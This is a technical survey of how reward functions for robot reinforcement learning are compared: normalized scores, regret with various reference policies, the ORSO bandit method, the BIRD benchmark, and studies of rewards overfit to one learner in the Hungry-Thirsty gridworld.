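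The score reported from the retest should be an average across runs. *STRIDE* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which compares rewards for training humanoid robots to run, instead reports the highest task-completion score from five training runs. For a reward with an average success rate of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs, the best of five would be about 0.67. A reward with the same average but more variation between runs would score even higher.

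Retesting only the winner shows how good it is, but not that it beats the runner-up, whose score may have been low by chance. To claim that one is better than the other, the designer needs fresh runs of both.

### The two baselines and the normalized score

Researchers usually compare the winning candidate with two other rewards. One is the success signal itself, used as a training reward and labeled "sparse" in papers. The other is the benchmark's reference reward, labeled "human". The sparse baseline shows whether the task needs a special training reward, and the human baseline shows how well an expert's reward does with the same learner.

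To average over tasks with different units, Ma and colleagues use a normalized score:

$$\frac{\text{method} - \text{sparse}}{|\text{human} - \text{sparse}|}$$

Training on the sparse reward scores 0, and training on the human reward scores 1 as long as it does better than the sparse one. Suppose that, for the cube, sparse training gives a success rate of 0.05 and the human reward gives 0.70. The difference is 0.65, so A scores $(0.80 - 0.05)/0.65 \approx 1.15$. If the human reward gave only 0.10, the candidates' scores would be much larger, although their own success rates would be the same:

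| Candidate | Success rate | Score with human at 0.70 | Score with human at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1.15 | 15 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.92 | 12 |
| C | 0.00 | −0.08 | −1 |

The large scores are also very uncertain. With 100 test episodes for each baseline, the difference of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.04. Moving the difference by one standard error in either direction changes A's score from 15 to roughly 9 or 58. If the two baselines are equal, the score is undefined. Some papers leave out the absolute value, so a method that beats both baselines gets a negative score whenever the human reward does worse than the sparse one.

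On Franka Cabinet, an Isaac Gym task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet, Gao and colleagues report 0.04 for sparse training and 0.11 for the human reward. The difference of 0.07 is about as large as each standard deviation (0.08 and 0.07). RF-Agent's best result on this task is 0.79, and dividing its gain over sparse training by that difference gives a normalized score of 10.7. RF-Agent's average normalized score over seven tasks is 2.68, but it would be 1.34 without Franka Cabinet.

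Liu and colleagues used the same two baseline figures for their own comparison, and there the task determines the ranking:

| System | Average over seven tasks | Average without Franka Cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 2.135 | 1.64 |
| RF-Agent | 2.625 | 1.49 |
| MLREF | 3.288 | 1.56 |

Liu and colleagues report that MLREF improves on the best earlier system by 25.2%. It scores 0.997 on Franka Cabinet, compared with 0.701 for RF-Agent, but Eureka has the highest average on the other six tasks. In Chang and colleagues' results, R2E scores 8.1 on Franka Cabinet, which raises its average from 1.36 to 2.49. R2E's average is higher than RF-Agent's with or without that task.

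Normalized scores from different papers are also hard to compare because the papers define the sparse baseline differently. Gao and colleagues define it as training on the evaluation measure, which for the four-legged Ant robot is forward speed. Chang and colleagues define it as training on a signal that arrives only when the agent completes the task. The sparse result on Ant is 0.14 in Gao and colleagues' paper and 1.00 in Chang and colleagues' paper.

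A fitness that is already a success rate doesn't need to be normalized. Liu and colleagues report plain success rates for their ten two-handed tasks, where MLREF averages 70.8% and Eureka 66.4%. Variation between the final training runs alone gives this 4.4-point difference a standard error of nearly four points, so it is weak evidence that MLREF is better.

### When the success signal is a good training reward

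Sparse training often fails, as it did in Lee and colleagues' ManiSkill experiments. On an Allegro robot hand task, Chang and colleagues report 0.06 for sparse training and 11.4 for the human reward.

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* that designers give up on sparse rewards too easily. They compared three rewards for a simulated two-joint arm that must move its fingertip to a target and stay there. The dense reward penalized distance from the target and gave 1 for each step inside it. The contact reward gave 1 for each step inside the target and 0 otherwise. The minimum-time reward was −1 on every step until the fingertip reached the target and had almost stopped, which ended the episode. They trained 30 agents on each reward with the same algorithm and tested every final policy on 500 episodes.

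The agents trained with the dense reward learned fastest. But by the end of training, those trained with the minimum-time reward reached the target about three times as fast on the easier version of the task and twice as fast on the harder one, and they stayed inside the target longer. Even when Vasan and colleagues scored all the agents by the dense reward, the minimum-time agents did about as well as the dense-reward agents on the easier version and better on the harder one.

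The rules for ending an episode may explain part of this. Only the minimum-time agents had to come almost to a stop to finish, and the agents with the other two rewards struggled to slow down that much. The experiment therefore compares whole task set-ups, not just three rewards. It still shows that a dense reward can speed up learning but lead to a worse final policy.

Training on the sparse reward worked when an untrained policy already reached the goal fairly often by accident. Vasan and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, at least ten successes in 20,000 random steps. The time limit on training episodes affects this count. When a real Franka arm had to find a bean bag, random motion found it about 13 times with a six-second limit but only 8 times with a thirty-second limit, probably because long episodes left the arm stuck in unhelpful positions. A designer can therefore adjust the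 time limit during training while keeping the final test's limit fixed.

With suitable limits, agents on four real robots learned to reach targets from camera images within about four and a half hours of robot experience. On the two robot arms, policies trained on the minimum-time reward were slightly faster than those trained on a dense reward.

The cube task would fail this test. Episodes last up to 400 steps, so 20,000 steps is 50 episodes, and to pass, an untrained arm would have to lift the cube and hold it for two seconds in one episode out of five. The poor results with sparse rewards on robot hands fit the same explanation, though those papers don't report how often an untrained hand succeeds. Counting accidental successes takes minutes in a simulator, so it makes sense to do it before writing any candidate rewards.

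Later work has also tried to make such tasks learnable without changing the reward. *DISCOVER* (2025) keeps a reward of −1 on every step until the agent reaches the goal, which ends the episode. It trains one policy on many goals, chosen by an automated curriculum, and scores the policy only on the target goal.

### Comparing the systems that write rewards

Papers on automated reward design usually report that their own system is the best, but they use different language models, tasks and training budgets. The BIRD benchmark addresses this by expressing 14 published methods as settings of a single program. The comparison covered six of them: Eureka, RF-Agent, REvolve, R*, CARD and RDA (Lee and colleagues). Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards for all six.

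Five of the methods trained 40 agents per search, in five rounds of eight. CARD, which writes one reward per round, trained four agents. The developers repeated the whole search five or ten times on each task, which captures variation between searches as well as between training runs.

REvolve, which maintains several separate populations of rewards and combines good candidates within each, did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came second to RDA on the other. None of the remaining methods consistently beat another by more than the statistical uncertainty. Giving each method the same budget required changing published settings, such as halving Eureka's batch from 16 to 8, so some methods might do better with their original settings.

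Fewer than half of the 21 tasks in this comparison use a sparse completion signal:

| Group of tasks | Number | How BIRD scores an agent | Sparse completion signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 10 | Share of episodes that meet the success condition on at least one step | Yes |
| Gym MuJoCo | 5 | Distance travelled, time balanced or final distance from a target | No |
| Assistax | 4 | Share of steps with the tool at its target and a force condition met | No, although each step is pass or fail |
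| HumanoidBench | 2 | Average forward speed, up to 1 m/s; for crawling, also time spent in the tunnel | No |

The methods also used different signals to choose among candidates during the search. Methods with access to a score ranked candidates by the success condition on Meta-World and by the return from the reference reward on the other three groups. RDA instead relied on a model that judged images of the trained agents.

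The developers also tested 30 individual design choices by switching them on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, with five searches for each combination on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- scoring the checkpoint with the highest return under the candidate's own reward
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- using task success as the fitness
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search

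If none of the 30 choices had any effect, 95% confidence intervals would still exclude zero for one or two of them by chance, so one of the four could be a false positive. The result for task success also has a simple explanation. Six of the nine tasks came from Meta-World, where the final score is a success rate, and a search that selects on the final measure should do better on it.

With 16 candidates in total, Eureka did about as well writing them all in one round as revising them over several rounds on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks. A single round gave the worst results on the other three, which were harder: opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object.

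## Computing regret from the success signal

A success rate of 0.80 may be close to the best that any policy can do on a task, or far below it. Regret measures the shortfall. For a candidate reward $R$,

$$\text{regret}(R) = J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J(\pi_R)$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the policy the learner produced from $R$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, and $J$ is a policy's fitness, which for the cube task is its undiscounted success rate. Ideally, the reference is the optimal policy, which has the highest achievable success rate.

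### Final and accumulated regret

The formula gives the regret of one finished policy. A designer who searches through many candidates can also add up regret over the whole search. Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile (2023), in *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees*, write the total after $T$ rounds as

$$\text{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[J(\pi^{*}) - J(\pi_t)\big]$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the optimal policy and $\pi_t$ is the policy in use in round $t$. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ORSO*, prefer to count the best policy found up to round $t$, because a designer who wants a fast robot will deploy the fastest policy so far and not the latest one. This version of the total can never be larger than the other.

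Suppose two ten-round searches both end with an arm that succeeds 80% of the time, and each had only arms that never succeed before finding it. One finds it in round 2 and the other in round 9. Measured against a perfect policy, both have a final regret of 0.20, but their accumulated regrets are $1 \times 1.00 + 9 \times 0.20 = 2.8$ and $8 \times 1.00 + 2 \times 0.20 = 8.4$.

Final regret is the relevant quantity for choosing a reward. Accumulated regret matters more when a robot has to do useful work while it learns, since every bad round then disrupts that work. In a simulator, bad policies along the way waste only computing time, so accumulated regret mainly measures how early the search found something good.

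### Stand-ins for the optimal policy

The designer usually doesn't know the optimal policy, because training was meant to find it. Researchers therefore use a substitute, and each substitute biases the regret differently.

The simplest reference value is a known upper bound. No policy can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the designer can set $J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) = 1$ without training anything. This overstates regret if no policy can succeed every time. If one starting position in ten puts the cube beyond the arm's reach, the best possible success rate is 0.90 and every regret is 0.10 too high. A fitness such as running speed has no obvious upper bound.

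A policy trained on the benchmark's human-written reward can also stand in for the optimum. Zhang and colleagues choose it partly because other researchers had tuned the learner's settings for that reward, which makes the policy a reasonable proxy. This choice understates regret by the gap between that policy and the optimum, which varies greatly between tasks. On Franka Cabinet, the human reward scored 0.11 and MLREF reached 0.997, yet a candidate that scored 0.11 would have zero regret.

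The designer can also use the best policy found so far as the reference. The optimum is at least as good, so this too tends to understate regret, and the best candidate always has a regret of zero, however poor it is. But a lucky top score makes the other candidates look worse than they are. The reference also changes whenever someone finds a better reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which presents the BIRD benchmark, scales scores on the Gym MuJoCo tasks so that a random policy gets 0 and the best method's average is 1. Adding a better method would lower every other method's score on those tasks.

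Finally, a second trained agent can serve as the reference. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, use one in PAIRED, a method that generates training environments such as mazes. A program called the adversary places the walls, the goal and the starting point. Two agents then attempt the maze: the protagonist, which is the agent the designer wants to train, and the antagonist. The adversary learns to build mazes with a high estimated regret,

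$$\text{regret} \approx \max_{\tau^A} U(\tau^A) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\big[U(\tau^P)\big]$$

which is the antagonist's best return $U$ over several attempts $\tau^A$, minus the protagonist's average return over its own attempts $\tau^P$. If a maze has no solution, both agents get zero and so does the adversary. It gets a high score only for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. Regret in PAIRED therefore ranks environments under a fixed reward, while a comparison of candidate rewards ranks rewards in a fixed environment.

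The same estimate could be used for rewards, but it can be too small if the antagonist hasn't learned to do the task well, or too large because it uses the antagonist's best attempt. Using the best attempt makes sense in a maze without randomness, where one success proves that a solution exists. But if the cube slips out of the gripper half the time, whatever the arm does, an antagonist with four attempts succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.5^4 \approx 0.94$. The estimated regret is about 0.44 on average, although the protagonist is already doing as well as possible. In their best-performing versions, Dennis and colleagues also replaced negative estimates with zero to reduce noise, which raises the average further.

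Dennis and colleagues worried that a single antagonist might stop improving, so they tried using the best agent in a population as the reference, and also tried using whichever of two agents was currently better as the antagonist. Agents trained with either version solved less complex mazes than agents trained with the original method. They attribute this to the adversary no longer being able to coordinate with one fixed antagonist, so the result doesn't show which estimate of regret is more accurate.

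### Regret for the three arms

In the cube example, the arms trained on candidates A, B and C have success rates of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.00, and the human reward gives 0.70. Zhang and colleagues normalize regret by dividing it by the human reward's score.

| Reference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect policy (1.00) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Best found so far (0.80) | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Human reward (0.70) | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
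| Human reward, normalized | −0.14 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

A's negative regret means its arm did better than the reference. No policy can beat the optimal one, so if the difference is real, the human reward did not produce an optimal policy. The difference could also be due to chance, since −0.10 is only 1.6 standard errors below zero. The standard error, 0.06 with 100 test episodes for each arm, does not include variation between training runs.

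The ranking is the same in every row. Subtracting success rates from a fixed number reverses their order, so the highest success rate always has the lowest regret, and dividing by a positive number doesn't affect the order. On a single task, regret therefore adds no information about which candidate is best. It does give an estimate of how much room for improvement is left, but that estimate depends on the reference.

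Averages across tasks are different. A reward is usually specific to one task, so these averages compare systems that write rewards. Suppose systems X and Y each write a reward for the cube task and one for opening a drawer:

| | Human reward | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, cube | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Success rate, drawer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average success rate | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
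| Average regret against a perfect policy | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Average normalized regret | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.43 |

X has the higher average success rate, but Y has the lower normalized regret. As with the normalized scores in the previous section, a low human score gives a task extra weight, so a change of 0.10 on the drawer counts seven times as much as the same change on the cube. Without normalization, this reversal can't happen if both systems are tested on the same tasks, because the average reference is then the same for both.

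BIRD's overall ranking counts wins, so it doesn't require a choice of reference. Within each task, it compares every search by one method with every search by another, and the higher score wins. The drawback is that a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 0.50.

A designer who cares about reliability can look at the largest regret instead of the average. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five environments, where a score of 75 or more is a success. One policy scores 75 in all of them. Five others each score 100 in four environments and 0 in the remaining one. Their average is higher, at 80, but their largest regret is 100, compared with 25 for the policy that always succeeds. Dennis and colleagues prove that minimizing the largest regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists and the gap between success and failure scores is larger than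 the variation within each group. A signal of 1 for success and 0 for failure meets the second condition.

### ORSO: dividing training time by regret

Training every candidate to the end uses most of the budget on rewards that turn out to be poor. In ORSO, Zhang and colleagues instead treat the choice of reward as a bandit problem. The standard example is a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays between trying out slot machines with unknown payouts and playing the one that looks best. Here, each candidate reward is a machine, playing it means training its policy a little further, and the payout is that policy's score on the task. Unlike a slot machine's average payout, this score changes as the policy learns.

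The search works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes a set of candidates. The system runs a random policy with each and discards any that crash or return infinite or undefined values.
2. Each remaining candidate gets its own untrained policy.
3. A selection rule picks a candidate. The learner trains that candidate's policy for 1% of the length of a normal training run, and the system scores the policy on the task.
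4. Step 3 repeats until one candidate has had a full training run. GPT-4 then writes a new set, half of it revisions of the best reward and half written from scratch. In later sets, this also happens if every candidate has too much regret compared with the best policy from earlier sets.
5. When the budget runs out, the system returns the best policy and its reward.

The selection rule that worked best uses regret balancing, which gives fewer turns to candidates that build up regret quickly, so that each candidate's total regret stays roughly equal. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan (2020), in *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection*, proposed a version that requires knowing an upper bound on the best learner's regret in advance. Pacchiano and colleagues removed this requirement by estimating regret from the scores.

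In their method, candidate $i$ has had $n_i$ turns with an average score of $\bar{u}_i$. It also has a coefficient $d_i$, which starts at the same value for every candidate, and $d_i\sqrt{n_i}$ serves as an estimate of the most regret it has accumulated. The next turn goes to the candidate for which this estimate is smallest. After that turn, the method tests whether

$$\bar{u}_i + \frac{d_i}{\sqrt{n_i}} + c_i < \max_j\big(\bar{u}_j - c_j\big)$$

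where $c_i$ is an allowance for noise that shrinks as the candidate gets more turns. If the inequality holds, the candidate is further behind the leader than its coefficient allows, and the method doubles $d_i$.

Since the method keeps $d_i\sqrt{n_i}$ roughly equal across candidates, a candidate with twice the coefficient of another gets about a quarter as many turns. If A, B and C ended up with coefficients of 1, 2 and 4, 100 turns would divide into about 76, 19 and 5. The method never eliminates a candidate. However, $\bar{u}_i$ averages over all of a candidate's turns, so a reward whose policy improves slowly at first can lose turns even after the policy has become good.

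Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for this rule under the strong assumption that one candidate dominates. After any equal number of turns, its total score must be at least as high as every other candidate's, and its average must keep rising. With high probability, the dominant candidate's coefficient then never doubles, and no other candidate gets ahead of it by more than one turn. A bound based on the dominant candidate's own regret also limits the regret from each other candidate. The search therefore does about as well as training the dominant candidate alone, but the result is still poor if every candidate is poor.

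The assumption excludes the case that Zhang and colleagues use to motivate their method, in which one reward leads early and levels off while another overtakes it, so neither dominates at all times. Pacchiano and colleagues' more general guarantee still applies, but it is weaker because it depends on the square of the largest regret coefficient that the best candidate has had at any point, including during a slow start.

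### ORSO's results and successors

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six Isaac Gym tasks. Two robot-hand tasks have sparse scores, which count the steps on which an object is within 0.1 radians of its target orientation. Two balancing tasks count the steps before failure, and two running tasks measure progress towards a target. The budgets were equivalent to 5, 10 or 15 full training runs, and each set contained 4, 8 or 16 candidate reward functions. They ran each combination of budget and set size with three random seeds.

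The baseline was uniform training, in which every candidate gets a full run, as in Ma and colleagues' Eureka. Even the largest budget, 15 full runs, would not cover one batch of 16 working candidates. At that budget, ORSO's average normalized score was 56% higher than the baseline's. With budgets of 10 runs or more, ORSO also outperformed the human-designed rewards on average. Zhang and colleagues estimate that ORSO on one graphics processor matches the human-designed rewards about as fast as uniform training does on up to eight.

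Better selection may not explain all of the 56%. The baseline had no check for broken code, and its first sets sometimes contained many rewards that didn't work. Comparing selection rules within ORSO is a cleaner test. Regret balancing did best on average, closely followed by Exp3, a rule that chooses candidates at random but favours those with good scores. Both beat greedier rules, which commit sooner to an early leader, though even those clearly outperformed uniform training.

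For these comparisons, Zhang and colleagues also plotted normalized regret relative to the human rewards, using the best policy found so far. This regret sometimes fell below zero, which shows that the search had outperformed the human reward but not how close it was to the optimum.

A separate experiment on the Ant robot gives a better reference. Zhang and colleagues ran ORSO on a fixed set of 96 candidates with a budget of 15 full runs, then separately trained agents on all 96 with five seeds each. The best reward averaged 10.24, and half of the rewards averaged less than 5.1. With regret balancing, the rewards that ORSO chose in different runs averaged 10.24, 9.77 and 9.55, so their regrets relative to the best of the 96 were 0, 0.47 and 0.69. Each ORSO run used less than a sixth of the training needed to run every candidate once in full. This is strong evidence that the method works on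 Ant, but Ant's score measures progress towards a target, which gives useful information much earlier than a completion signal would.

ORSO dates from 2024, and later systems save training time in other ways. Two of them, LaRes and ROSKA, are among BIRD's 14 methods, which don't include ORSO. LaRes trains a separate agent on each reward and lets all the agents learn from shared experience. It uses Thompson sampling, a bandit rule that picks each option with its estimated probability of being the best, to choose which agent collects new experience. ROSKA starts each new policy from a mixture of the best earlier policy and a random one, and uses short training runs to choose the proportions.

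*LLM-ALSO* (2026) applies a similar idea to teams of agents whose reward can change during training. At a checkpoint, the system trains a short branch with each proposed reward change and one with no change. The unchanged branch serves as a reference policy, because a proposal is worth adopting only if it does better than making no change. Each branch lasts 300,000 steps in a run of about two million, or 500,000 in a run of ten million.

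Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, go back to giving every candidate the same amount of training and try to reduce the number of candidates needed. They found that 77% of the 684 candidates in a tree search neither improved on the best reward nor appeared in a later prompt. In their system, a language model can consult the full record of past candidates, including failures, before writing new ones. With equal budgets, the system's average success rate on ten two-handed tasks was 29.9% higher than the average of the systems they compared it with.

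### When every agent fails

If the human reward and all the candidates have a success rate of zero, every regret against the human reward is zero. An optimal policy would also have zero regret against an optimal reference. Using a perfect policy as the reference makes every regret 1.00, and normalizing by the human score gives zero divided by zero. These results can't distinguish bad rewards from a task the learner couldn't master with any reward, so it is important to report the success rates alongside the regrets.

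The candidates may not be equally bad. An arm that never succeeds in 100 test episodes could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%, and an arm at 3% may be much closer to learning the task than one that never touches the cube.

Regret balancing doesn't help when every average score is zero. No candidate can be far enough behind the leader for its coefficient to double, so the search divides its budget evenly among the candidates, just like the uniform training it was meant to improve on.

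PAIRED is designed to give impossible mazes a regret of zero, but this can prevent learning from starting. Dennis and colleagues tried an adversary that chose the contents of the grid one square at a time. The agents trained with it solved mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 for the standard version. They suspect that the untrained adversary produced mostly impossible mazes, so neither agent could learn and the regret gave the adversary no signal to learn from.

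A designer can show that the task is possible by having a person or a scripted controller complete it. That leaves the rewards, the learner and the training budget as possible causes of failure. An easier version of the task, such as one where the cube starts in the gripper, may produce enough successes to tell the candidate rewards apart, but their ranking might not hold for the full task.

### The assumptions behind a regret figure

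The success signal must be correct because any error in it carries over to regret. For example, an arm that cracks the cube but always passes the height test has zero regret, even when compared with a perfect policy. Zhang and colleagues call the need for a predefined task score a key limitation of ORSO, and give the example of a robot that should walk with a "nice" gait. Regret can also account for uncertainty about the true goal, but this requires a set of possible true rewards, which a later section discusses.

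The size of the regret is also meaningful only if the reference is close to the optimum. B trails the human reward by only 0.05, but if the best possible success rate is 0.95, its true regret is 0.30. A poor reference doesn't affect the ranking on a single task. The section after next covers methods that can bound regret without training any agent, by measuring how far a candidate is from the true reward.

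Candidates must be trained for long enough before their regret is compared. Suppose A's success rate has levelled off at 0.80, while B's is at 0.65 and still rising by 0.05 per million steps. If that continues, B will catch up after three million more steps, so A's lower regret holds only for the current training budget. The reference policy needs enough training too, since an undertrained one makes every candidate's regret too low.

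A search that stops training some candidates early also relies on early scores to predict later ones. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) tests this on training settings, not rewards, using successive halving, which repeatedly drops the worse half of the candidates and trains the rest for longer. Halving matched or beat the standard settings on most tasks with about half the compute needed to try every candidate, but it missed the best candidate on a task with the robot Spot.

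In BIRD, stopping training early according to each candidate's own reward gave mixed results. On four Meta-World tasks, one version of the system used 10.7 million steps per search with early stopping and scored 0.13 above RDA. Without early stopping, it used 24.8 million steps and only matched RDA. A gentler stopping rule used 19.4 million steps and also did no better than RDA. With only three to five searches per version, the confidence intervals overlap, so it isn't clear whether early stopping helped or hurt. A designer can check whether early ranks predict final ranks on a new task by training a few of the dropped candidates to the end.

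## Testing whether the ranking holds for other learners and environments

The success rates of 80% for candidate A and 65% for candidate B come from one training algorithm with one group of settings, on one table with one kind of cube. A different algorithm or table could reverse the order. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* writes the learner as $\mathcal{A}_M$, where $M$ is the environment, so the designer is scoring $F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$, which depends on the learner and the environment as well as the reward function $R$.

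Sorg's argument about limited agents gives a reason to expect the ranking to reverse between some learners, because a reward can make up for a learner's limits and those limits differ. For example, a learner that explores badly may need a bonus for reaching towards the cube, but the same bonus may distract one that explores well.

### A definition of reward overfitting

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, borrow the term "overfitting" from supervised learning, where a model can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones. Their counterpart to an example is a learning context $d$, which consists of an algorithm, its settings and an environment without a reward. Let $F(R, d)$ be the fitness of the policy that context $d$ produces from reward $R$. A reward $R_1$ is overfit to a set of contexts $D_1$ if some other reward $R_2$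 does worse on that set but better across a wider range of contexts $D$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d \sim D_1}[F(R_1,d)] > \mathbb{E}_{d \sim D_1}[F(R_2,d)]$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{d \sim D}[F(R_1,d)] < \mathbb{E}_{d \sim D}[F(R_2,d)]$$

If A beats B with the designer's algorithm but B has the higher average over five algorithms, A is overfit to the designer's algorithm. Whether a reward counts as overfit depends on $D$, which the designer has to choose. The definition is also all-or-nothing, and almost any winner of a narrow search will meet it, because the best reward for one context is rarely the best on average. Measuring how much fitness the winner loses in other contexts is more useful.

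### Thousands of rewards in the Hungry-Thirsty world

Booth and colleagues tested this in a version of the Hungry-Thirsty world with 200-step episodes. They write each reward as a list of four values, one per state, in this order: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither. They chose each value from nine options between −1 and 1 and left out rewards that obviously favour standing at the water, which gave them 5,196 candidates.

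They trained ten Q-learning agents on each candidate reward function for 2,000 episodes and counted the steps without hunger throughout training, out of a possible 400,000. They repeated this with other discount factors and another learning rate, which sets how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates.

A second experiment compared four algorithms: Q-learning, DDQN (which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network), and PPO and A2C (which adjust the policy directly). Training neural networks is slower, so Booth and colleagues used only 107 rewards, all written by participants in their user study, and trained for 5,000 episodes.

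They compared rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. If there are no ties, $\tau$ is the number of pairs of rewards that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Contexts compared | Rewards | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
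| Discount 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

With $\tau = 0.07$, the rankings from two contexts agree on about 54% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Even PPO and A2C, the most similar of the algorithms, agree on only about 63%.

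Some individual rewards were good with one learning algorithm and useless with another. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, out of a possible million. Booth and colleagues picked this reward for its large gap, so chance probably exaggerated the difference. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, still a ninefold difference.

Changing the discount can alter what the agent should do, as well as how easily it learns. The reward function [−0.05, −0.1, 1.0, 0.5] averaged about 99,000 at a discount of 0.99 and 10,000 at 0.5. It penalizes a hungry agent slightly more when the agent isn't thirsty, so drinking lowers the reward immediately and helps only once the agent reaches the food, at least five steps away. At a discount of 0.5, a reward five steps away keeps 3% of its value, and the agent does better by staying thirsty.

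The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] has the opposite pattern, with about 13,000 at 0.99 and 94,000 at 0.8. Sorg's calculation offers a possible explanation, which Booth and colleagues didn't test. A penalty of 1 on every step adds up to −100 at a discount of 0.99 but −5 at 0.8. Estimates that start near zero therefore have to fall much further at 0.99, and the agent spends far longer exploring.

### The task metric as a training reward

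For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1]. A reward of this form had failed with Singh and colleagues' Q-learning agents, which explored too little. PPO and A2C get a small bonus for keeping their choices varied, which may be enough for them to find the food in such a small world.

A reward closely related to the task metric also did well with Q-learning. Each Q-learning context had a different winner in the first test, so Booth and colleagues retrained the leading rewards 1,000 times each. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the winner for a context beat a reward that had led in another context. Both exceptions involve [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the winner at a discount of 0.99. This reward depends only on hunger and is the task metric on a different scale, with a small penalty for hungry steps. In the retest, it averaged about 107,000 at a discount of 0.8,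 compared with 88,000 for the reward that had won there in the first test. It also scored slightly higher than the first-test winner at a discount of 0.5.

One simple reward did well at all three discount factors, but the ten runs in the first test were too few to show this. It did not do as well at the higher learning rate, where it averaged 54,000 and the best reward averaged 77,000.

### How much the low correlations prove

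Noise lowers a rank correlation even when two learners agree about which rewards are good. Suppose they agree perfectly, but chance adds as much variance to the measured scores as the true differences between rewards do. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected result is

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(0.5) = \frac{1}{3}$$

Chance would have to add about eight times as much variance as the true differences to lower $\tau$ from perfect agreement to 0.07. That seems unlikely for ten-run averages that range from near zero to over 100,000. Still, the evidence doesn't include the correlation between two separate batches of runs with the same learner, which would show how high $\tau$ could have been.

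Many of the 5,196 rewards are also nearly equivalent. For example, [0, 0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0.5, 0.5] rank every policy identically. The order of such rewards is close to arbitrary in any context, and thousands of these pairs move $\tau$ towards zero. A designer choosing among 16 quite different rewards might well see more agreement.

The rankings also depend on the score, which, like Singh and colleagues' fitness, totals performance over all of training. They therefore partly measure learning speed, which is likely to depend more on the learner than the quality of the final policy does. The experiments also all use one gridworld. They establish that large reversals happen, but the near-zero correlations may not carry over to a robot arm with a handful of candidates scored after training.

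### How practitioners design rewards

Overfitting matters more because most designers tune their rewards to a learner. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had used trial and error on their most recent reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. The reward designers described their process for eight of these publications, and in all eight cases they had adjusted the reward's terms or weights until the agent drove satisfactorily.

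Knox and colleagues object that tuning a reward by trial and error adapts the problem to suit one solution. If researchers later use the reward to compare algorithms, the one they tuned it on has an unfair advantage. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers train for longer once they have settled on a reward, so even the designer's own final run is a new context. They accept trial and error for designing a separate shaping reward, which is part of the solution rather than the problem, and when watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what the task requires.

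Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, an hour to train the best Hungry-Thirsty agent they could. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. Nearly all (97%) shaped their reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone.

Booth and colleagues then retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings. They counted a participant as having overfit if a discarded reward beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 with at least one algorithm. Of the 22 participants they could assess, 15 (68%) had overfit. One of them discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

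This criterion is easy to meet. A gap of 20,000 over 5,000 episodes is four steps per episode, and with three algorithms and about three discarded rewards, a typical participant had about nine chances to be counted as overfitting. The test also leaves out the participant's own algorithm, so it can't show that the submitted reward was better there, which the definition requires. When Booth and colleagues compared averages over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfit. This figure is probably fairer, and it is still high for such a simple task.

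### Rewards that encode the wrong task

Some submitted rewards would have failed with any learner, because the best possible policy under them doesn't do the task. Booth and colleagues checked for this as follows:

1. Take one layout of food and water, and compute the optimal policy under the submitted reward with value iteration. This algorithm repeatedly updates the value of every state from the values of the states that can follow it, until the numbers settle.
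2. Do the same for the task metric.
3. Run both policies for 100 episodes with the same random seed and count the steps without hunger. The reward is valid for this layout if the counts match.
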